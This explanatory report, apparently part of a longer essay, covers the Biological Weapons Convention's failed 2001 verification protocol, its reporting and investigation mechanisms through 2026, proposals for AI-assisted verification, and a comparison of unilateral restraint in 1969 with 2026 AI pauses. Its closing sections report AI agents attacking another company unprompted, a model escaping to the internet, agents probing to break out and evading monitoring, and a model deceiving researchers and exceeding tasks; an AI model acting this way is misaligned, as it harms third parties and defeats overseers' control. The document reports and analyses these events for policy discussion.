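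Mahley's critics also overreached. They argued that the Ad Hoc Group's mandate contained nothing about uncovering illicit activity, yet they accepted that the protocol should deter violations. A government that sees no chance of being caught is unlikely to be deterred. NTI describes the aim better, as providing more information about dual-use sites and so complicating a violator's plans. The draft was an improvement by that modest standard, but it did not meet Mahley's standard of a system that could find violators reliably, and no biological treaty was likely to.

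### Biodefence and the secret projects

The United States had the largest biological defence programme that any participant had described, and Mahley argued that it therefore had the most to lose. An enemy might use a list of the agents a country studies, and where it studies them, to work out which attacks that country cannot yet resist. Mahley saw no way to fix this by redrafting, because exemptions that protected honest defence work would also let a violator hide banned work, while declarations without exemptions would reveal too much.

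The dilemma was real, but the United States had helped to create the version he was criticising. According to Pearson and colleagues, it had successfully pressed for fewer defence sites and production plants to be subject to declarations and visits. It then cited the gaps left by these exemptions as a reason to reject the text.

Six weeks after his speech, on 4 September 2001, a New York Times article revealed more about what the government had been protecting. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported that the United States had secretly copied the major steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. The work had begun under President Clinton. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon team had set up a small germ factory in Nevada, which Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits to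 Defensive Germ Research* (2001) described as an attempt to see the problem from a terrorist's point of view. According to International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), a Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed the same day that the Defense Intelligence Agency was studying whether to develop a modified strain of anthrax.

The White House called the research purely defensive, RFE/RL (2001) reported, and the Pentagon maintained that all of it complied with the Convention. That defence is plausible for the anthrax strain, because nobody can test a vaccine against a new strain without having it. The model bomb is harder to justify, because Article I's allowance for protective work does not extend to weapons. The government could answer that it had designed the model for study and not "for hostile purposes". Its legality would then depend entirely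 on its makers' intentions. Nixon's 1969 directive had left the same question open when it allowed research into "offensive aspects".

The Times of London wrote that observers saw the projects as one reason the administration rejected the protocol. The timing fits, and the draft would have required a yearly summary of defence activities, in which the projects would have been awkward to describe or to leave out. But the administration had several other reasons to dislike the text, and no public document shows that the projects were decisive.

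The Nevada factory is evidence for both sides of the verification debate. If a small team could build a working plant without attracting attention, then Mahley was right that inspectors would struggle to find one. But the factory also shows why other governments needed information about American work. A foreign intelligence service that discovered a secret germ factory and a copy of a Soviet bomb would have had reasonable grounds to suspect an offensive programme, and it could not have seen the intentions that distinguished the American work from one.

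Foreign governments said little in public. One European official, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, said the revelations would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate defence. A later article, *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against them. That effect is difficult to measure, but as the official feared, any government with a secret programme could now describe it in the words the United States had used.

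### Trade secrets and the drug industry

Mahley explained that visitors to a biological plant could learn trade secrets just by looking around. The size of the equipment suggests how much the company expects to sell, and the layout of a production line may give it an advantage over competitors. The company could hide these things, but visitors might still infer them, and hiding them might make the company look guilty.

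Governments had some practical evidence on this. While VEREX was meeting, the Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The hosts reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial confidentiality. Evans Medical had a similar experience with its Russian visitors in 1994.

Three cases are a small sample, and the governments that hosted the trials wanted inspections to work. The trials also revealed little about whether inspectors would detect a violation, because they took place at lawful plants. But they did show that a well-prepared company can admit inspectors without losing its secrets, and Mahley gave no example of a secret lost in a trial.

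The industry's fears were genuine. PhRMA, the association of American drug makers, opposed routine visits, and Pfizer was angry about its experience in 1994. Tóth had tried to meet these objections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*, many large pharmaceutical companies would have received no transparency visits until the protocol's first review. Even after that, the whole of the United States would have received at most seven visits a year. If the country had thousands of relevant sites, as Mahley claimed, any one company would have been very unlikely to receive a visit.

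The American arguments about detection and trade secrets were therefore in some tension. A visit so short, rare and restricted that it could hardly find a weapons programme was also unlikely to ruin a drug company. Both arguments could still be true, since a rival can learn a plant's capacity from a glance that reveals nothing about a weapon. Of the reasons the United States gave, the risk to trade secrets had the least evidence behind it.

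### Export controls and the December conference

Like the United States, several developing countries were an obstacle to the protocol. They wanted it to limit national export controls, or at least to allow appeals when another country refused to sell them biological equipment. They relied on Article X, which promises exchange for peaceful purposes. Their main target was the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mostly Western states coordinate their controls on dual-use goods. Mahley quoted one demand that such arrangements dissolve once the protocol took effect, and another that the text drop all references to commercial secrets. Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, lists the threat to export controls among the main American concerns.

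Tóth's text promised the developing countries cooperation on disease and biotechnology, but it gave them neither a common export regime nor an appeal, so it is uncertain whether they would have accepted it. In *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (Sood 2001), India's ambassador still expressed confidence on 25 July that the group could conclude a protocol. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, recorded a more cynical view among the delegates that some countries may have rushed to endorse the text because they expected the Americans to block it. If so, their endorsements are poor evidence that they would have signed it.

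The other countries could in principle have continued without the United States, because the draft would have taken effect after any 65 ratifications spread across the regions. Pearson and his co-authors urged them to finish the text that year. But the group worked by consensus, and few governments wanted to open their own laboratories under a system that left out the country with the largest biological industry and the largest declared defence programme.

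The Fifth Review Conference opened in November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September and while investigators were still looking for whoever had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. These events made biological weapons a much more urgent subject but did not bring the two sides closer. Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Draft Final Declaration* (2002) shows that by the morning of the last day, 7 December, the contested passages of the draft were still unsettled. The American delegation then proposed to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Its European allies, who had received no warning, were furious, and the delegates suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing outright.

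The convention's members never ended the mandate they agreed in 1994. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which came out of the verification talks that members resumed after 2022, still leaves that decision in place.

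## The treaty without inspections, 2001 to December 2026

The suspended Review Conference resumed in November 2002. Its members agreed on a programme of yearly meetings that left out verification, and they did not formally take the subject up again for twenty years. Meanwhile, the Convention kept gaining members. Kiribati became the 189th in May 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). That leaves only eight states that have neither ratified nor acceded.

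None of these 189 governments has to admit an inspector. Instead, they exchange yearly reports through a small office in Geneva, and the UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged attack.

### Yearly reports

The Second Review Conference agreed on the confidence-building measures in 1986, and the Third widened them in 1991. Every April, each government is expected to send the others a set of forms on its high-containment laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants, relevant laws and publications, and unusual outbreaks of disease. The forms also cover any offensive or defensive programme it has run since 1946. The commitment is political, so a government that sends nothing does not breach the treaty. Governments that report may keep their forms from the public.

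By 9 December 2025, 117 members (62 per cent) had reported for that year, the sixth annual record in a row. The other 72 had sent nothing. Many of them probably have little biological work to report or nobody free to fill in the forms, so a missing report is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

A false report is the greater problem. The Soviet Union took part from the first round in 1987, when its secret programme was close to its largest, and no one was responsible for checking its forms against the facts. The forms still have some value because they commit a government to a written account. If a defector or a satellite photograph later points to a laboratory the government left out, other members can ask why.

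### The support unit

The Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, started work in 2007 with three staff. The 2022 Review Conference added a post, partly for work on peaceful cooperation. The draft protocol would have created an organisation with about 250 staff.

The unit organises meetings, collects the yearly forms and runs a database in which members can offer or request help. It also manages donations that pay for experts from developing countries to attend meetings, including 33 experts in August 2026. It has no mandate to judge whether a report is true.

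Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the Working Group, complained in December 2025 that the Convention's budget "still mirrors a 20th century view of biological warfare". According to estimates from August 2025, the first phase of the measures under negotiation would cost two to three times the current budget. The sums are small compared with the cost of nuclear or chemical inspection, but many finance ministries allow no increase in their payments to international bodies. Some members do not pay what they already owe, and delegates have discussed payment plans for those three or more years behind.

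### Investigating an attack

Any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack to the secretary-general, who can order an investigation without a vote in the Security Council. He has no inspectorate of his own, so he chooses a team from a list of experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. The team can interview witnesses, examine patients and take samples, but it needs a country's consent to enter.

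In 2013 such a team went to Syria and found clear evidence of a sarin attack near Damascus, but its mandate did not include naming the attacker. The mechanism has never confirmed a biological attack, so nobody knows how well it would work for one. A team would have to distinguish a deliberate release from a natural outbreak, perhaps weeks after the first cases.

The mechanism achieves part of what Britain wanted in 1969. But it covers only the use of biological weapons, so it would not have given anyone the right to investigate Biopreparat or the accident at Sverdlovsk.

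On 20 October 2026 Russia and 17 other states, including China, Iran, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Algeria, asked the secretary-general to organise a review of the mechanism's rules. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the request in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules date from October 1989, and their core has not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990.

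There is a reasonable case for reviewing them, since investigators can now sequence an organism's genes in the field, which nobody could do in 1989. However, the passage Sputnik quotes calls for a review but includes no specific proposal. A review would also let governments reopen the only veto-free international procedure for investigating a biological attack. If they used the review to require the Security Council's approval or the agreement of all members, the mechanism would lose its main advantage.

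### American accusations

In April 2025, the U.S. State Department (2025) published what seems to be the latest public edition of its annual compliance report, covering 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report warns that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran raises concerns about their adherence to the Convention. It also claims that China's military continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications and used artificial intelligence in the work. Earlier editions stated outright that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes.

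The previous year's edition, which the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* quotes, describes Chinese work on marine toxins and "possible development of toxins for military purposes". China replies that it complies with the Convention and has never had an active biological weapons programme. Russia, North Korea and Iran also deny having one.

Outsiders can do little to check these accusations, because the intelligence behind them is secret and the research is often dual use. A scientist may study a marine toxin to make a painkiller, an antidote, a detector or a weapon. The United States was right about Sverdlovsk when many scientists doubted it, but wrong about Iraq's stockpile in 2003. Its reports are a good reason to ask the four governments for an explanation, but they are not proof. The United States has taken none of these accusations to the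 Security Council under Article VI, where Russia and China could veto an investigation of themselves or of the other two.

At the Munich Security Conference in 2026, European governments reported that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a nerve poison from dart frogs. The Russian government denies responsibility for his death. Giordano notes in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* that governments have so far treated the case as a violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although a toxin made for hostile use also falls under the biological treaty. This is practical, because the chemical treaty has laboratories and an inspectorate to which governments can send a sample.

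### Russia's complaints about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that laboratories there had been developing biological weapons with American support. The Pentagon had paid for work at Ukrainian laboratories since 2005, under a programme first set up to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. The American and Ukrainian governments replied that the laboratories monitored disease in people and animals and that all their work was peaceful. In March the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

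Russia first called for a consultation under Article V, and members met in Geneva in August and September 2022. It was the second formal consultation in the treaty's history. The first, in 1997, dealt with Cuba's charge that the United States had spread a crop pest. Russia presented its documents, and the United States and Ukraine answered, but the members could not agree on a conclusion.

In October Russia lodged the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of investigation. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed because it got only two of the nine votes it needed, and the three votes against would have vetoed it even if every other member had supported it.

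The vote shows how few governments Russia had convinced, but it cannot establish what happened in the laboratories, because the three countries could still have refused if the charge had been true. The case against Russia's claim rests on the lack of convincing evidence for it. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the accusations as years of Russian disinformation.

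The episode also shows that the lack of inspections can hurt an innocent country. Ukraine and the United States could deny the charge and explain their work, but the Convention had no inspectors who could visit the laboratories and report that the charge was false. Russia has since proposed that the yearly forms cover military laboratories abroad, which would prolong the dispute.

### The Working Group

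The Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group in December 2022 and gave it seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group had 60 working days over four years and decides by consensus. Under its draft final report, members would establish a committee of up to 25 experts to advise on science, a fund and advisory body for peaceful cooperation, and a larger support unit. They would also create another working group, open to every member, to discuss compliance and verification.

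This last proposal falls far short of inspections. Under a plan from August 2025, the new group would meet for 20 days a year between Review Conferences to consider possible measures. Delegates pointed out in December that even if negotiations on a binding agreement began at once, a new organisation would need a decade or more to start work. Even if the members agree on everything in the draft, inspectors are unlikely to enter a laboratory before the later 2030s.

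The Review Conference had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, fifty years after the Convention took effect. Many members wanted a special conference that year to set up the science and cooperation bodies early. Russia blocked the plan in December 2024 by interpreting the group's mandate differently from the plan's supporters. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, then set out their own interpretation in a working paper.

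By the last afternoon of the December 2025 session, delegates had only reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half the text. Russia spoke more often than anyone else. Richard Guthrie, who writes the daily reports for CBW Events, could not tell whether the Russian delegation cared about the details or was stalling.

The yearly meeting of all the members opened on the following Monday, 15 December. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the Ninth Review Conference had set aside three days for each such meeting. Russia objected to the rules for observers, as it had in 2023 and 2024, and without agreed rules of procedure the members could not discuss anything of substance. The chair suspended the meeting for consultations, which were meant to last 20 minutes but took 90. The members then settled the dates for 2026 and closed the meeting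 the same day. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. The members have not properly discussed their budget, or how to bring in the states that have not joined, at any yearly meeting since 2022.

Progress was faster in 2026. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates raised the agreed share of the text from about 60 per cent to 75 per cent in one week in February. Meyer warned them that what was left "may be the most difficult parts". After the August session, the support unit put the agreed share at 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

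That figure makes the report look closer to adoption than it is. It includes text that delegates have accepted only in informal talks, and they can change their minds. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that several did so on the first day in August, to Meyer's visible frustration. Even text that the full meeting has accepted is provisional, because members need not stand by any paragraph until they adopt the whole report. The percentage also measures the amount of text, and delegates accepted most of the easy paragraphs first.

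### What members still dispute

| Subject | Positions | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force of verification measures | China wants a binding protocol; the United States has questioned references to binding measures; some members would combine binding and voluntary ones | Nearly all the verification text provisionally agreed |
| Scope of verification | The United States wants to concentrate on Articles I and II; others want to cover more of the treaty, some of them including Article X | Compromise wording drawn from Article I |
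| Sanctions and refused exports | Some importing countries want to challenge refusals; exporting countries want to keep the final decision | Partly agreed |
| Fund for peaceful cooperation | The United States objects to donors that are not members; the Netherlands and most others who spoke want contributions from bodies such as the European Union | Open |
| Decisions in the new bodies | Some members want consensus throughout; others fear that it gives each government a veto | Open; Meyer set it aside |
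| Powers of the yearly meeting | Some members want it to take decisions between Review Conferences; others would reserve these for the Review Conference | Open; Meyer set it aside |

The dispute over exports also troubled the protocol negotiations in the 1990s, and no wording has ever satisfied both sides. Guthrie considers it probably the hardest subject. In August India and Norway led the search for a compromise and made some progress by returning to phrases that earlier Review Conferences had accepted.

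The argument about scope matters more for verification. Under a system limited to Articles I and II, inspectors would look for weapons. If it also covered cooperation under Article X, they might have to judge whether rich countries share enough equipment. Developing countries understandably want disarmament and cooperation treated equally, but inspectors cannot measure cooperation as they might measure a stock of growth medium, and a system that had to do both would be harder to design. The case for including Article III is better because it is also a ban, forbidding members to pass weapons to anyone else. Several delegations made this kind of argument when they resisted the American proposal in February.

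CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the draft. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation on the Convention. But the daily reports show that the United States was also isolated on several points. It alone resisted a wider pool of donors, and it did not make its reasons clear. It also wanted to remove references to regional and gender balance among the scientific experts. In 2022 it had wanted members to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists developed with Chinese involvement, but in August it proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them.

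Meyer has tried to stop single governments from blocking the work. At Canada's suggestion, he began rejecting any amendment that only one delegation supported, and told the members that "consensus here is not a veto – this is not the Security Council". This helps with individual paragraphs, but any member can still block the final report by refusing to adopt it.

The group has five working days left, in a final session that UNODA lists for 7–11 December 2026 in Geneva. The annual meeting should follow on 14–16 December and set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. Meyer wants the group's report to include measures that the 2027 conference can put into effect at once, because otherwise they might have to wait for the next one in 2032.

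Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many members would pay for four more years of talks after a failure. He has heard individual delegates suggest working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. The Protocol contains no promise of cooperation, so negotiators would not have to balance demands for cooperation against demands for verification. But it bans only use, so this route would strengthen investigations of attacks and do nothing about secret production.

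### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had since been reluctant to discuss verification. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no explanatory document followed.

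Officials gave more detail on 15 December, at an event alongside the members' meeting that Russia had just cut short. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments collect information and fill in the confidence-building forms. He said it might also flag problematic research, monitor supply chains and help to detect an outbreak early or trace its source. He also proposed that companies making DNA to order improve their screening for dangerous requests. He was cautious about verification, and spoke of AI "possibly" supporting "eventual verification measures".

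The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal to that month's Working Group session. At the event, an NGO representative asked how officials would prepare AI for verification, establish that it worked and keep people's confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped the questions.

Opinions differ on whether the speech was still useful. Fluegel, writing shortly before the December meetings, argued that its technical content mattered less than the political opening. The United States had changed its tone, and Russia had called the idea "brilliant". He wanted members to offer projects that would appeal to the administration, such as exporting American AI tools to help poorer countries with their reports. The Trench described the speech as a list of possible uses only weakly connected to verification.

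American conduct in the Working Group supports the sceptical view more than the hopeful one. In February 2026 the United States tried to narrow the scope of future verification talks, and in August it questioned references to binding measures. It allowed nearly all of the compromise text on verification to go forward, so the change of tone may have had some effect. But the reports of the 2026 sessions contain no sign that it turned the president's idea into a proposal other members could negotiate.

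### What AI could add

The confidence-building forms are the easiest place to start. They arrive in several languages, and the support unit has too few people to study more than a hundred of them. Software could translate them, compare each country's forms from year to year and check them against public sources. If a government listed two high-containment laboratories, but scientists at a third institute in the country published work that requires such a laboratory, the software could flag the mismatch and another member could ask about it. The explanation might be a clerical error, a different national safety standard or a site the government wanted to hide.

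Publications can also show who works with whom, which organisms they study and when a group of specialists stops publishing. None of this is strong evidence on its own, because scientists retire or take jobs in industry, and an analyst could have taken Biopreparat's civilian research at face value.

Software could use trade data to repeat the calculation that exposed Iraq's missing growth medium, and do so for many countries and materials at once. The main obstacle is that customs records often group fermenters with other industrial machinery, and companies regard their sales as confidential. Even perfect records would help less with countries whose vaccine industries are large enough to hide missing material.

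Better screening would make inspections more productive, as extending the earlier invented example shows. Of 5,000 dual-use sites, 5 are doing illicit work. Software screens all of them using public and commercial data, correctly flagging 60 per cent of the illicit sites and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the lawful ones. Inspectors then visit the flagged sites and, as before, catch 80 per cent of the illicit sites they visit and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the lawful ones.

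| | Illicit sites flagged | Lawful sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After screening by software | 3 | about 250 | about 1 per cent |
| After visits to those sites | 2.4 on average | about 5 | about 32 per cent |

The software has cut the inspectors' work from 5,000 visits to about 253. But a government that relied on the software alone would accuse more than 80 lawful sites for every illicit one. The visits make the software's list useful, provided that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the software's. The two illicit sites the software missed remain undetected, and they may well be the ones a competent violator has kept out of publications and trade records.

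These error rates are invented, and real ones would be very hard to establish. Developers can test a system that reads X-rays on thousands of confirmed diagnoses, but historians know of only a handful of biological weapons programmes, mostly from before the internet, and any that stayed secret are missing from the record. A government planning a violation could also run similar software on its own data and adjust its behaviour until nothing stood out. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, an institute of the American National Defense University, warns that the same algorithms could help violators subvert both the treaty and the system monitoring it.

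Governments might also distrust a shared system. Guthrie asked whether it might learn from secret national data and leak it, and whether governments would accept results that nobody could fully explain. If the United States built the system and it flagged a Chinese institute, China would want to see the reasoning and the data. The United States might be unwilling to show either, but would want to see both if a Chinese system flagged Fort Detrick.

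Members would also have to agree on what a flag means, since Article I depends on purpose as well as quantity. Software can estimate whether a quantity is unusual only if it has reliable data on the quantity and on the institute's normal work. Governments would then need rules on who may see the result, how quickly the accused country must answer, when a visit follows and who decides whether there has been a breach. Negotiators spent six years on these subjects in the 1990s.

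UNSCOM could follow up the gap in Iraq's records with interviews and further inspections. However good their software, officials who found a similar gap today could ask the government for an explanation under Article V, but the government could refuse to let anyone in to check its answer.

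## Unilateral restraint in AI and the 1969 precedent

In 1969 the United States could renounce biological weapons without knowing what the Soviet Union would do, because it expected to be better off without them either way. A company or state considering a halt to work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, would have to ask whether it would also be better off stopping whatever its rivals did. Several conditions made the American decision easier or more believable, and AI developers lack most of them.

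### The conditions of 1969 compared

The biological arsenal was cheap and hardly anyone in Washington thought it useful, whereas frontier AI is the main business of the companies that build it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The technology also matters to governments. In an essay on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing it.

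Nixon could give up biological weapons such as anthrax because the United States kept its nuclear weapons. A company that stops training new AI models has no such substitute. It can rely on its existing models for a while, and Anthropic believes that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, the processing power needed to train AI. But any lead will shrink if others keep developing AI while the company pauses.

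Defence is also harder to separate from the dangerous work in AI than it was in biological weapons. After 1969 the Army could go on developing vaccines and detectors without a weapons factory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If they are right, a developer that stopped work on AI for long would also fall behind in defence.

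In 1969 only the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended biological weapons, and only mildly, whereas AI development has the support of investors, paying customers and parts of several governments. Even so, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, according to IFP, an American policy institute. They asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, rather than asking their own employers to stop alone.

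Nixon won praise for giving up biological weapons partly because most people found them disgusting. People who use AI to write a report or check a spreadsheet are unlikely to feel that way about it. Any comparable disgust is directed at particular uses, such as help with biological weapons.

Nixon could also define what he was giving up, once he had separated biological from chemical weapons and settled the status of toxins. This is much harder to do with a general-purpose model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first in scientific tests that include analysing real biological data, and OpenAI rates the same model "High" for biological and chemical risk, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI can withhold the dangerous uses and still sell the scientific ones only by controlling what each customer may do.

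The last condition is that the renounced capability takes a long time to rebuild. The Pine Bluff factory would have taken years to reopen, so other countries had some reason to believe that the renunciation would last. A company that pauses training keeps its chips, staff and code, and can start again the same day. This makes a pause easy to try, but it gives others little reason to believe that the pause will last. If rivals use the pause to move ahead, though, the company cannot recover the lost time.

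### A payoff example

An example with invented numbers makes the difference between the two cases clearer. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to continue with a technology or stop, and each scores the results by its own interests. With biological weapons, the United States scores 2 points more by stopping than by continuing, whatever the Soviet Union does. It therefore needs no promise from Moscow and no inspectors, and it would still stop if it had misjudged Soviet intentions.

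Suppose two AI developers each score 0 if both race and 3 if both stop, since stopping together gives them time to make their systems safe. A developer that stops alone scores −5. Whether a developer does better to stop when the other stops then depends on what it would score by racing alone.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 0 | 4 in one version, 2 in the other |
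| Developer stops | −5 | 3 |

If racing alone is worth 4, the developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 0, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both stopping. A mutual promise to stop does not help, since each side would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing alone might be worth only 2, for example because a lone racer can still lose control of what it builds. The developer then prefers to stop if its rival stops, and to race if its rival races. This is an assurance game, and a promise to stop can work if each side believes the other.

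If the rival stops with probability *p*, stopping has an average value of 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, and racing has an average value of 2*p*. Stopping is better only when *p* exceeds five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. More rivals make that threshold harder to reach. With four rivals, each independently 95 per cent likely to stop, the chance that all four stop is about 81 per cent, so racing still has the higher average value if a single racer is enough to cause the loss.

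The developer would need much less confidence if a mistake did less harm. If it would soon notice a rival racing and could restart with a loss of only 1, just over 50 per cent confidence would be enough. A short pause has this advantage over a permanent renunciation, although a rival has less reason to trust it.

Much of the argument about restraint in AI is about which scores are right. If the main danger to a company is that its own system escapes, stopping alone removes that danger and deserves a higher score than −5. If the danger comes from whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful system, stopping alone may only change who builds it first. Racing alone could also be worth 4 to a company and much less to everyone else, because the company keeps the profit while the public bears much of the risk.

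### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic explained its reasoning in a report that June. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind without making the world much safer. The pause Anthropic described therefore required well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective checks, and both the United States and China to take part.

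Yet in those same months Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept the model from release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company can thus refuse to promise a pause and still pause. Without a commitment, it can respond to what its rivals do, but they cannot count on its restraint when making their own plans.

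OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research systems, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security reported significant costs and delays, and an estimated 20 per cent increase in computing for the activity OpenAI now monitors.

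In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI alone decided to restart, after cutting off the models' internet access and repairing flaws that its own agents had found while trying to break out. Three weeks after the restart, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed that an earlier review had found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this.

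Also in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. On 17 November the company instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to be rated "High" by the company for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had withheld a faulty product for less than two months without giving up the capability.

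All three steps were unilateral, and OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But they were closer to a manufacturer stopping a production line after an accident than to Nixon's decision, because OpenAI had good reasons to fix systems that attacked other companies, whatever its competitors did.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and about the attack on Hugging Face. His plan had three steps:

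1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify it.

Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *I Love Technology but I Love People More*), and supported access for independent evaluators. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) considered such agreement between major laboratories rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

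Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes his assurance that no security incident had caused the delay. The delay is therefore the closest of the year's pauses to voluntary restraint.

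The waiting period is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap to pressure from competition and investors. A company that trained three such models a year could use only its older models in this research for 42 days a year under Anthropic's rule, and for 180 to 270 days under the proposed law.

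Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can tell when the work begins. It also points out that in October the company's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk, before Amodei presented it as an act of responsibility. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its sales.

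Other evidence suggests that the delay changed more than the schedule. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. It also says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that this will make up some of the lost time.

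| Step | Conditional on rivals? | Duration | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | No | February to June | Over; a newer version came out in November |
| Pause described in Anthropic's June report | Yes | Never begun | No agreement |
| OpenAI stops reinforcement learning, August | No | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September | No | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
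| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Permanent for that version | Successor on sale since 17 November |
| Anthropic admits evaluators | No | No end date | METR has begun work |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No | At least six weeks | Due to end in January unless extended |
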